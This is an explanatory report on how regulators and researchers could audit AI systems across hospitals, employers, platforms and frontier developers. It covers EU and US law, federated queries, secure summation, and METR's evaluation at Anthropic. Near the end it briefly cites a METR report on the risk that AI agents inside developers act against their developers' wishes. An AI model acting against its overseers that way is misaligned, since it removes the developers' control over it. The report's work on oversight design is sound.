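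Individual records will usually travel to an environment that the access body provides, so the design is closer to an enclave than to a federated network. Member states can make an exception for "trusted" data holders, which keep the data in their own secure environments. But a trusted hospital also assesses each application for its data and recommends a decision, apparently even if the auditor wants to examine that hospital's own AI. The access body doesn't have to follow the recommendation, and it should review applications to audit a hospital's own AI especially carefully.

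### Opt-outs, secrets and named hospitals

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason. An opt-out applies to permits and requests that an access body approves afterwards. Member states may let public health bodies, and others working for them, use the records of people who have opted out if the work is important and they can't get the data another way in time. A private auditor acting alone wouldn't normally qualify.

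Opt-outs could harm audits of small groups the most. In the invented sepsis audit, the minority group had only 35 cases. If a third of those patients had opted out, about 23 would remain, and the auditor couldn't assume that the alert worked equally well for those who opted out.

A vendor may object that its software's inputs and outputs reveal trade secrets. The regulation doesn't exempt such data automatically. The hospital must say which parts need protection and why, and the access body decides what safeguards to use. The access body must refuse access if no safeguard can deal with a serious risk. The vendor would have less to object to if the auditor asked for totals.

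The European rules are better for auditors than the American networks' rules in at least two ways. Users must not try to identify patients, but the regulation's list of their duties doesn't ban identifying hospitals, although a permit could. Users must also publish their results, normally within 18 months of finishing. But access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them, so a regulator couldn't use this system for a confidential investigation.

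The regulation also provides a way to warn patients without the auditor needing to know who they are. An auditor who makes a significant finding about someone's health must report it to the access body, which tells the hospital. The hospital then informs the patient or the patient's doctor under national law.

### The AI Act's access to developers

The health data regulation gives an auditor access to patients' data but not to the software. To examine the software, European authorities can use the AI Act of 2024, which regulates both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale.

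Suppliers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale, throughout their lifetime. The data can come from the hospitals that use them. The supplier does this monitoring itself, so it isn't an independent audit, but it should leave records that an authority can check. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027.

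For a medical device, the authority is usually the national body that already supervises such devices. It can demand the supplier's documentation and the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, if necessary through remote access. It can get the source code only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs the code to assess compliance, and has already exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. An audit that compares the system's outputs with patients' outcomes wouldn't normally need the code.

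A private auditor has no such right and would have to work for an authority or get the supplier's consent. An authority that has the supplier's test data still needs hospitals' records to find out what happened to patients. An audit with full powers would therefore use both laws, which won't be possible until 2029.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. This is the closest either law comes to requiring the output logs that audits need. But the Act doesn't require every log to contain each patient's score, and six months may be too short. Suppose an alert fails in December and an auditor applies for records on January 1. The access body could take until April to issue the permit, and the hospital until July to supply the data. By then the hospital might have deleted December's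 logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

### New dates and an old product

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. The new dates depend on the type of system:

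| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A supplier that has sold even one unit of a model before the new date can generally keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A sepsis alert that reaches its first hospital in July 2028 could therefore escape the new duties at hospitals that buy it years later. Frequent updates would make this harder, but someone would have to decide which updates count as significant.

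The Commission must also decide, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. The decision matters to anyone who wants to audit medical AI in Europe, because the Commission may limit the requirement that a system be able to record events. The supplier's monitoring duty and the authorities' right to documents are not among the parts it may limit.

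The Omnibus made it easier to audit AI systems for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, which can prevent a hospital from checking whether software works equally well for different groups. The AI Act originally let only suppliers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The amended Act extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI. They may use the data only if no other data would work, and they must protect them and delete them afterwards.

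They also can't share the sensitive data with other parties, so an outside auditor couldn't use this rule to collect patients' ethnicity from fifty hospitals. But each hospital could count its own missed cases by ethnic group and send the auditor anonymous totals. The rule allows this but doesn't require it, so a hospital could decline.

Some medical uses of AI will come under a different supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, unless product law covers them, as it does medical devices. It would therefore probably supervise a general chatbot that doctors consult, if the chatbot isn't a medical device. The office can inspect a company's premises, order the company to give access to its systems and keep relevant data, and appoint independent auditors.

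### What the FDA can demand

After an AI device goes on sale in the United States, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but don't have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients don't have to report anything.

Price gathers evidence that these reports reveal little about AI. Manufacturers submit almost 97 per cent of reports about medical devices, and nearly a third of all reports arrive late, mostly by more than six months. Babic and colleagues studied AI devices and found that five products accounted for 98 per cent of the reports filed from 2010 to 2023. Most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction". If a sepsis alert misses cases, the failure might never be reported, because a patient who dies without a warning looks like any other patient who dies of sepsis.

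The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, under section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices. According to Coleman and Pencina, the device must be likely to cause serious harm if it fails, have significant use in children, stay in the body for more than a year, or support life outside a medical facility. A sepsis alert that the FDA regulates could plausibly meet the first condition, but the agency has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

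An order under section 522 also applies only to the manufacturer, which must still get data from hospitals. HIPAA lets hospitals provide the data, but the FDA has no general power to make them run an auditor's program, keep an output log or hand over patients' charts.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 encourages makers of AI devices to include a monitoring plan when they apply to sell a product, but generally doesn't require one. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency hopes to complete its guidance on AI devices during the 2027 fiscal year and to draft separate guidance on generative AI. A manufacturer can already get approval for a plan of future changes and then release those changes without a new application. For example, software that examines photographs of skin could start accepting images from new smartphone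 cameras that meet agreed specifications. This reduces paperwork, but hospitals may receive more versions that the FDA hasn't reviewed individually, so an auditor would depend even more on a log of which version was in use.

In December 2025 the FDA announced that, for some device applications, it would no longer always require the identifiable patient records behind evidence from routine care. Companies had been reluctant to use large databases and hospital networks because they often couldn't hand over such records. A federated network that returns only totals might now be able to support an application, provided the FDA finds the data reliable enough. But the change applies to evidence that a company chooses to submit, and it doesn't create an audit or require a hospital to take part in one.

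### Clinical AI that the FDA doesn't review

A lot of the software in hospitals falls outside this system. Coleman and Pencina give several examples that the FDA doesn't review:

- tools that a health system builds for its own patients
- prediction models that come with health-record software, including Epic's
- software that listens to consultations and writes the notes
- software that handles insurers' requirements for approval before treatment.

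The result can seem arbitrary. Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI device that assesses sepsis risk, went through the FDA's process for new types of device, but Epic's sepsis model, which has a similar purpose, did not.

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device. The FDA has since revised its interpretation of that exclusion several times, most recently in January 2026. An audit programme that covered only FDA-regulated devices could lose a product whenever the interpretation changed.

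Another federal office has partly filled the gap by requiring suppliers of certified health-record software to disclose how they trained the AI in their products and how well it performs. These disclosures could help an auditor decide what to test, but they don't show how the AI works at each hospital. In December 2025 the government proposed to withdraw some of these requirements.

### Who would catch the third hospital?

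In the invented sepsis audit, the alert caught 60 per cent of cases at some hospitals but only 30 per cent at another. Several American proposals for checking medical AI would handle that problem differently.

In a 2024 article in the medical journal JAMA, Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". Non-profit and commercial laboratories would collect representative data from many health systems, test AI products on that data and publish reports that hospitals could consult before buying. The Coalition for Health AI, which promoted the idea, would certify the laboratories but not become one itself. A hospital with no data scientists would get an independent test, and several hospitals could use the same test.

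Such a laboratory could find the problem only by testing data from the third hospital and reporting the result separately. Shah and colleagues also wanted laboratories to monitor products after sale, but a laboratory working with stored data wouldn't see how staff use the alert.

Coleman and Pencina review the objections to these laboratories. Some critics expect rich academic hospitals to dominate the data, so that the tests would provide little evidence about poorer ones. Others, including some members of Congress, worry about regulatory capture, in which the companies under review gain control of the rules. Large technology companies could fund the laboratories or supply their computers while selling products that compete with those being tested. Nobody has settled who would pay. Hospitals are short of money, and a laboratory that depends on developers' fees has an incentive to please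 them.

These are serious objections to particular owners and funders, but they don't rule out independent testing. A laboratory could refuse money from AI companies, disclose its funding and test every product the same way. It would still need copies of many hospitals' records unless it sent the models to the hospitals, as MedPerf does.

### Retesting without sharing code or records

Coleman and Pencina propose retests that keep the code and patients' records private. The retests are part of a plan to concentrate on devices that could seriously harm patients and whose outputs may be unpredictable. For devices that keep learning after sale, the manufacturer would repeat its original tests, if possible after one month, three months, six months and a year, then every year. It could reuse the data and pass marks it had already given the FDA, so hospitals wouldn't need to assemble new test cases.

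Retesting a model on the original data is an easy way to find out whether the model has changed, but it can't detect a change in the patients. A fixed sepsis alert would give much the same answers on that data every year, even if it had stopped working well at the third hospital. Retests on old data would also have missed the sharp fall in accuracy that Price describes for sepsis models in 2020, when the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital.

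The retests would also apply to few products at first. Price reports that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that changes its own parameters automatically. Coleman and Pencina recommend monitoring unpredictable devices, such as language models, in real use. This monitoring would be more likely than the retests to find a local failure.

Hospitals and manufacturers would pool their totals in a registry similar to a federated network. AI agents at each hospital would extract the figures from its records. Health-record software companies could help, but Coleman and Pencina think they shouldn't run the registry, because many of them also sell AI. Liability insurers might contribute money, since they have a financial interest in preventing injuries.

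The weak point is that hospitals and the manufacturer would review bad results before deciding whether to tell the FDA, partly to avoid sending it problems caused by the local patient population or poor installation. They could easily attribute the third hospital's result to one of these causes, but the patients there would still have missed out on treatment. The manufacturer would also have an incentive to blame the hospital. A better rule would send every result beyond an agreed limit to the regulator and the manufacturer at the same time, with space for both sides to comment.

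Participation would be voluntary. Manufacturers might join to limit their legal liability, as Coleman and Pencina expect, but they might equally stay away for fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit. Hospital groups are also trying to avoid more responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they asked the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products.

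### Sharing successes as well as failures

Price argues that a monitoring system should collect good results as well as bad ones. Suppose the first hospital catches more sepsis after it sends alerts to a specialist nurse instead of every doctor on the ward. The third hospital needs to know this, even if a safety regulator doesn't. The infrastructure that reports poor performance for one group of patients could also report unusually good performance for another at little extra cost.

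This would give hospitals a reason to join beyond avoiding blame. Price's example is Epic's Cosmos, which uses patient records from many health systems to predict what will happen to similar patients, and which only Epic customers who contribute data can use. Price doesn't want a single company to control this kind of learning, and thinks nobody should keep information about how AI performs secret.

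Price doubts that hospitals will invest less in improving their use of AI if competitors can copy the improvements, because hospitals mostly make them to treat their own patients better, and they are cheap compared with developing a new product. That seems right for hospitals, but a developer that has paid for a large study may be less willing to share the results.

Changes in how staff work are also hard to capture in totals, so someone has to describe what the first hospital did, and others have to judge whether it would work elsewhere. Oversight can conflict with learning, because staff may report mistakes more openly to colleagues who want to improve care than to a regulator who can withdraw the product. A network that did both would need to tell hospitals in advance which information the regulator would see.

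Coleman and Pencina also discuss a proposal to leave the checks to each hospital, through an accredited unit like those that oversee medical laboratories. A competent unit at the third hospital would probably find the fault, since it would use local data. But it would be judging its own employer's purchase, and other hospitals might never hear of the result. Repeating the checks at every hospital would also be expensive. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney model and fit it into a hospital's routine, which would come to $4.5 million at fifty hospitals. Developing the model was estimated to cost just over $215,000.

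| Proposal | Would it find the third hospital's problem? | Who might distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance laboratories | Only with data from that hospital and a separate result | Companies or large hospitals that fund the laboratory |
| Targeted retests | Not with the manufacturer's original data | The manufacturer and hospital, which review problems first |
| Oversight joined to learning | Yes, if the hospital has to measure and report its results | Hospitals that report mainly their successes |
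| Accredited hospital units | Probably, if the unit has enough skilled staff | The hospital that bought the product |

### Separating the roles

None of these organisations should control the whole process. A regulator is best placed to choose the questions and act on the answers, because it has legal powers and doesn't sell AI. An independent coordinating centre could write the programs and combine the results. It should have no AI products of its own and take no funding from AI developers for particular audits. Hospitals would run the programs, subject to inspection. Developers could comment on the method beforehand and on the findings afterwards, but shouldn't be able to block either. Sentinel already divides the work roughly this way for drugs.

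American regulators would still need a way to make hospitals answer queries. Price suggests using the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. CMS has already made hospitals report how many patients return within 30 days, and has tied payments to the results. CMS could pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they share how well it performs and how staff use it. An audit programme could add the condition that hospitals keep output logs and answer approved queries.

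This would reach hospitals that would never volunteer, and could cover software that the FDA doesn't regulate. It would also give small hospitals some of the money they need to comply. But CMS, the FDA and NIH all belong to the same department, so a single political decision could still weaken the audits, just as the department's contract dispute interrupted N3C. Funding for a fixed term and a legal duty to publish results would make the audits harder to weaken.

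## Could the same method check AI systems outside medicine?

Hospital networks can count an AI system's mistakes because they already had four things. Many organisations hold records independently of one another, shared codes let one query run everywhere, the records show what happened to the patient afterwards, and a public funder pays for staff and software between studies. Other fields have only some of these:

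| | Hiring and lending | Online platforms and chatbots | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data holders | Many employers and banks | One company per service | One company per model |
| Shared codes | Few in hiring, more in lending | Few | Few |
| Recorded outcomes | For people who got the job or loan | What users did on the service, rarely what happened later | Test scores and internal measurements |
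| Funding for outside checks | Project by project | Project by project, partly from industry | Non-profit evaluators |

### One vendor, many employers

Hiring and lending are the closest to medicine. Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model each have their own records of patients and what happened to them. Similarly, a company that sells software for screening job applications may have hundreds of customers, each with its own records of who applied and whom it hired. Banks that buy the same credit-scoring model each know which of their borrowers repaid.

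Employers have no equivalent of PCORnet's common data model, so someone would have to define "rejected by the software" as carefully as eMERGE defined diabetes. Banks already count how many days a payment is overdue, which makes their outcomes easier to compare. But they may not know which demographic group a borrower belongs to. US lenders generally have to record the race and sex of mortgage applicants, but generally may not ask about either for most other consumer loans.

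Neither employers nor banks can observe how a rejected person would have done. Doctors face the same difficulty when they act on a warning and the patient never bleeds. Banks can partly solve this because a person turned down by one bank may have borrowed from another. If the banks matched customers with tokens, as PCORnet does with patients, they could sometimes see whether that person repaid. However, if every bank used the same model with a similar cut-off, they would all reject the same people, and no bank could see whether those people would have repaid.

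Without outcome data, an auditor can still compare how often the software recommends men and women. But employers may refuse to supply even those counts, because the counts could support a discrimination lawsuit.

### A hundred payrolls in Boston

Boston's employers had a similar fear about sharing pay data. In 2013 the city asked the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with local employers, to lead a study of the city's gender and racial pay gaps. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that businesses supported the idea but worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing their payrolls. The outside parties that the organisers asked to hold the data also worried about lawsuits. Boston University then offered a form of secure summation, which hospitals can also use to combine small counts.

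Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the method. Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, such as the total for women. It sends the disguised total to the university's server and the random number to an independent organisation. That organisation adds up all the employers' random numbers and sends only the sum to the server.

Suppose three employers pay their female staff $4 million, $7 million and $9 million (invented figures), and add the random numbers 512, 238 and 871 to those figures, in millions. The server receives 516, 245 and 880, which total 1,641. The random numbers total 1,621. The server subtracts 1,621 from 1,641 and gets $20 million, without learning what any one employer pays.

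The project took two years to go from idea to working system, partly because the researchers had to explain the method to wary businesses. They also designed the system for people with little technical training, who needed only a web browser and a spreadsheet. A session usually lasts two weeks, and employers can submit their figures at any time during it and correct mistakes by resubmitting.

The 2016 results covered more than 112,000 employees and $11 billion in annual earnings, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. Women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, when 101 organisations supplied 125,000 employee records. Women earned 88 cents, up from 79 in 2023, but the gap between white employees and employees of colour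 widened from 27 to 31 cents. The 2016 and 2025 collections each covered about 11 per cent of the area's workforce.

This is good evidence that competitors will keep contributing to joint totals on a sensitive subject for years. But participation is far from complete. Boston University's *The BWWC Effective Practices Conference* counts more than 200 employers that had pledged to work towards closing the gaps and to share their data, about twice as many as contributed in 2025.

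The project also promises not to blame employers, which an auditor often can't promise. The Council's director says employers trust it because it does "not point fingers at them". Massachusetts has since adopted the university's system for statewide reports. Boston University's *BU Hosts Secretary Jones to Mark Workforce Equity Milestone* quotes the Council's co-chair as saying that the state collects employers' filings "for economic progress not employer punishment". An employer might be less willing to contribute to an audit that could lead to a fine.

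A 2024 state law requires employers with at least 100 staff to file pay data reports. Project leader Mayank Varia estimates in Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* that participation in the first statewide run was about 30 to 40 per cent, so a legal duty may not produce full participation immediately.

### Why a joint total can mislead

An auditor of hiring software would need to adapt the Boston calculation. In this invented example, the software treats men and women equally at both employers:

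| Employer | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Shop chain | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

The combined figures make the software look heavily biased against men, but only because more women applied to the employer with more vacancies. A different mix of employers could hide real bias.

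To avoid this, the employers could calculate, as the hospitals did in the sepsis audit, how many women the software would have recommended if it had treated everyone at each employer alike. The answers are 20 and 320, which add up to the actual number, 340, so the joint total shows no bias. Bias in opposite directions at two employers could still cancel out, so the employers could also use secure summation to count how many of them exceeded an agreed limit. This might reveal that three out of forty had a problem without identifying them.

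Those three would need to know. Boston's system could help here because it privately shows each participating employer how it ranks against the others. An employer could use such a ranking to fix its settings or complain to the vendor.

Finding the cause would be harder. The Boston researchers could see that men's pay had fallen while women's had stayed fairly stable, but their data couldn't explain why. They also have to agree on the questions before a session begins, so testing each new explanation would require another session. A regulator who suspected illegal discrimination would probably need individual records from the employers concerned.

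### Researchers' code on LinkedIn's data

An online platform usually holds all the records of how its algorithms treat users, so no group of independent sites can check its figures. Outsiders have instead tried sending their questions to the company.

The best-known trials came from the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, online companies and civil society groups against extremist content on the internet. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes pilots in 2023 with LinkedIn, Twitter and the video platform Dailymotion. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied a tool called PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data they can't see. *OpenMined*, a case study published by the British government, reports that the software ran at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, where four outside researchers sent queries and received results.

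The researchers studied recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that users see. OpenDP, whose software added differential privacy to the results, reports that LinkedIn made available about 70 million rows of data on impressions, or times when LinkedIn showed something to a user. The tools included synthetic data, much like OpenSAFELY's dummy data. Bejan (2024) explains in *How To Study Data That You Do Not Have Access To* that the researcher sees only results that an administrator has checked.

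These trials showed that a company can answer outsiders' questions about a live AI system without handing over its users' data or its code. They are weaker evidence that the answers would hold up in a dispute, because the companies had agreed to take part and the researchers had to rely on them to supply the right records. Part of the money also came from the industry, and OpenMined announced that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had pledged $500,000 for this line of research. An audit programme shouldn't depend on the support of the company being audited, though the pledge doesn't mean Microsoft influenced the results.

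A chatbot company could use the same tools, but its records are even less suited to measuring harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the company has the conversation but usually doesn't know whether the user took the dose. An auditor could count dangerous answers once there was an agreed definition of them, but would need hospitals' records to count injuries.

### Europe's vetted researchers

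The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to internal data. This requirement applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large online platform or search engine.

A researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Act. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that applicants must show in detail that they meet the law's conditions. These include belonging to a research organisation, being independent of commercial interests and keeping the data secure, so a journalist or a commercial auditor would normally need another route. The research must also help to detect or understand "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal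 content.

The coordinator approves the researcher and sets the technical and legal terms of access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. The platform can ask for changes to a request, for instance to protect trade secrets, but it can't replace the researcher with a more sympathetic one. In this respect the law is much better for auditors than the OpenMined trials.

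Access has been slow, however. Regulators began assessing applications on October 29, 2025, and had received 49 by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. The wait had lasted nearly seven months, which is longer than PCORnet typically takes to return a count.

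Some of the delay may arise because the process is new. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected application so that others can avoid rejection. The regulators are also writing guidance for applicants.

The Commission can fine platforms that don't comply with the Act, and has already fined X. The Act also requires platforms to share public data with researchers. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to answer, and to answer truthfully if it thinks someone could catch a lie. But even vetted researchers have to get the data from the company they are studying.

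### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Companies that develop the most capable AI models hold even more of the evidence themselves. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Only Anthropic had the records of its experiments and unreleased models, so no federated network could have measured the speedup.

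Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that their access still had limits.

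METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, which combined benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The evaluators could investigate such differences by asking staff and looking at more data, which an auditor limited to a fixed query could not have done.

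The public can check much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but Anthropic was both the company under examination and the one deciding which information the reason covered. N3C's download committee could also block a table, but its role was to protect patients and hospitals rather than whatever was being studied.

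METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, though they have to trust METR's judgment about what that evidence contains.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, which shows that the company could narrow the assessment halfway through. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

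Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator can still need a company's permission for the next assessment even if it refuses the company's money.

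METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had given it a private version of an August report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable, either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The November assessment was probably harder to publish because it dealt with research methods that competitors could copy.

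### Fifty answers or one

Suppose fifty hospitals use the same chatbot and each logs 1,000 conversations about drug doses, 40 of which contain dangerous advice. If one hospital falsely reports none, the overall rate falls only from 4.0 to 3.9 per cent, and that hospital looks suspicious next to the other 49. If the developer holds all 50,000 conversations, it can reduce the reported rate to zero with a single change to its database, and the auditor has no other records to check against. The audit would also lose only 2 per cent of its data if one hospital refused to take part, but it could not go ahead if the developer refused.

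Having many sites doesn't guarantee this protection. Fifty employers may all fear the same lawsuits and tend to give the same flattering answer. They may also all rely on logs from the vendor's software, so one fault in that software could remove the same failures from every employer's records. An auditor should therefore ask who benefits from a wrong answer and who created the original record, as well as how many organisations replied.

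When one company holds all the data, secret test cases are probably the best substitute for other sites. A hospital knows which fictional patients an auditor has loaded into its database, but an auditor can use a chatbot through ordinary accounts and keep copies of the conversations without the company knowing which users are auditors. If the company deleted a random 5 per cent of its log, the chance that 100 independent test conversations would all survive is about 0.6 per cent. A dishonest company would be more likely to delete only the dangerous answers, so the test cases would need to include enough conversations that produced them.

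The company could also regularly publish a digital fingerprint of its log before it knows what an auditor will ask, as MedPerf's hospitals do with their test data. But the fingerprint can't reveal conversations that the company never recorded.

Some records also exist outside the company. Businesses that build a chatbot into their own services may keep logs, and users can often download their conversations and give them to researchers. Volunteers won't be typical of all users, though, a problem RECOVER also had when it asked patients for their health records.

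None of these checks would have helped much with METR's question, because outsiders can't plant cases in a company's private research. Auditing that research requires legal powers or a better agreement about redactions. The EU's AI Office already has such powers over some developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without revealing it to competitors, though more people could leak it.

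A less drastic option is to give a regulator the full report and let someone outside the company decide what to remove from the public version. The evaluator's contract should also fix the scope of the work in advance and guarantee access for the next assessment, so that the evaluator doesn't lose access for writing a critical report.
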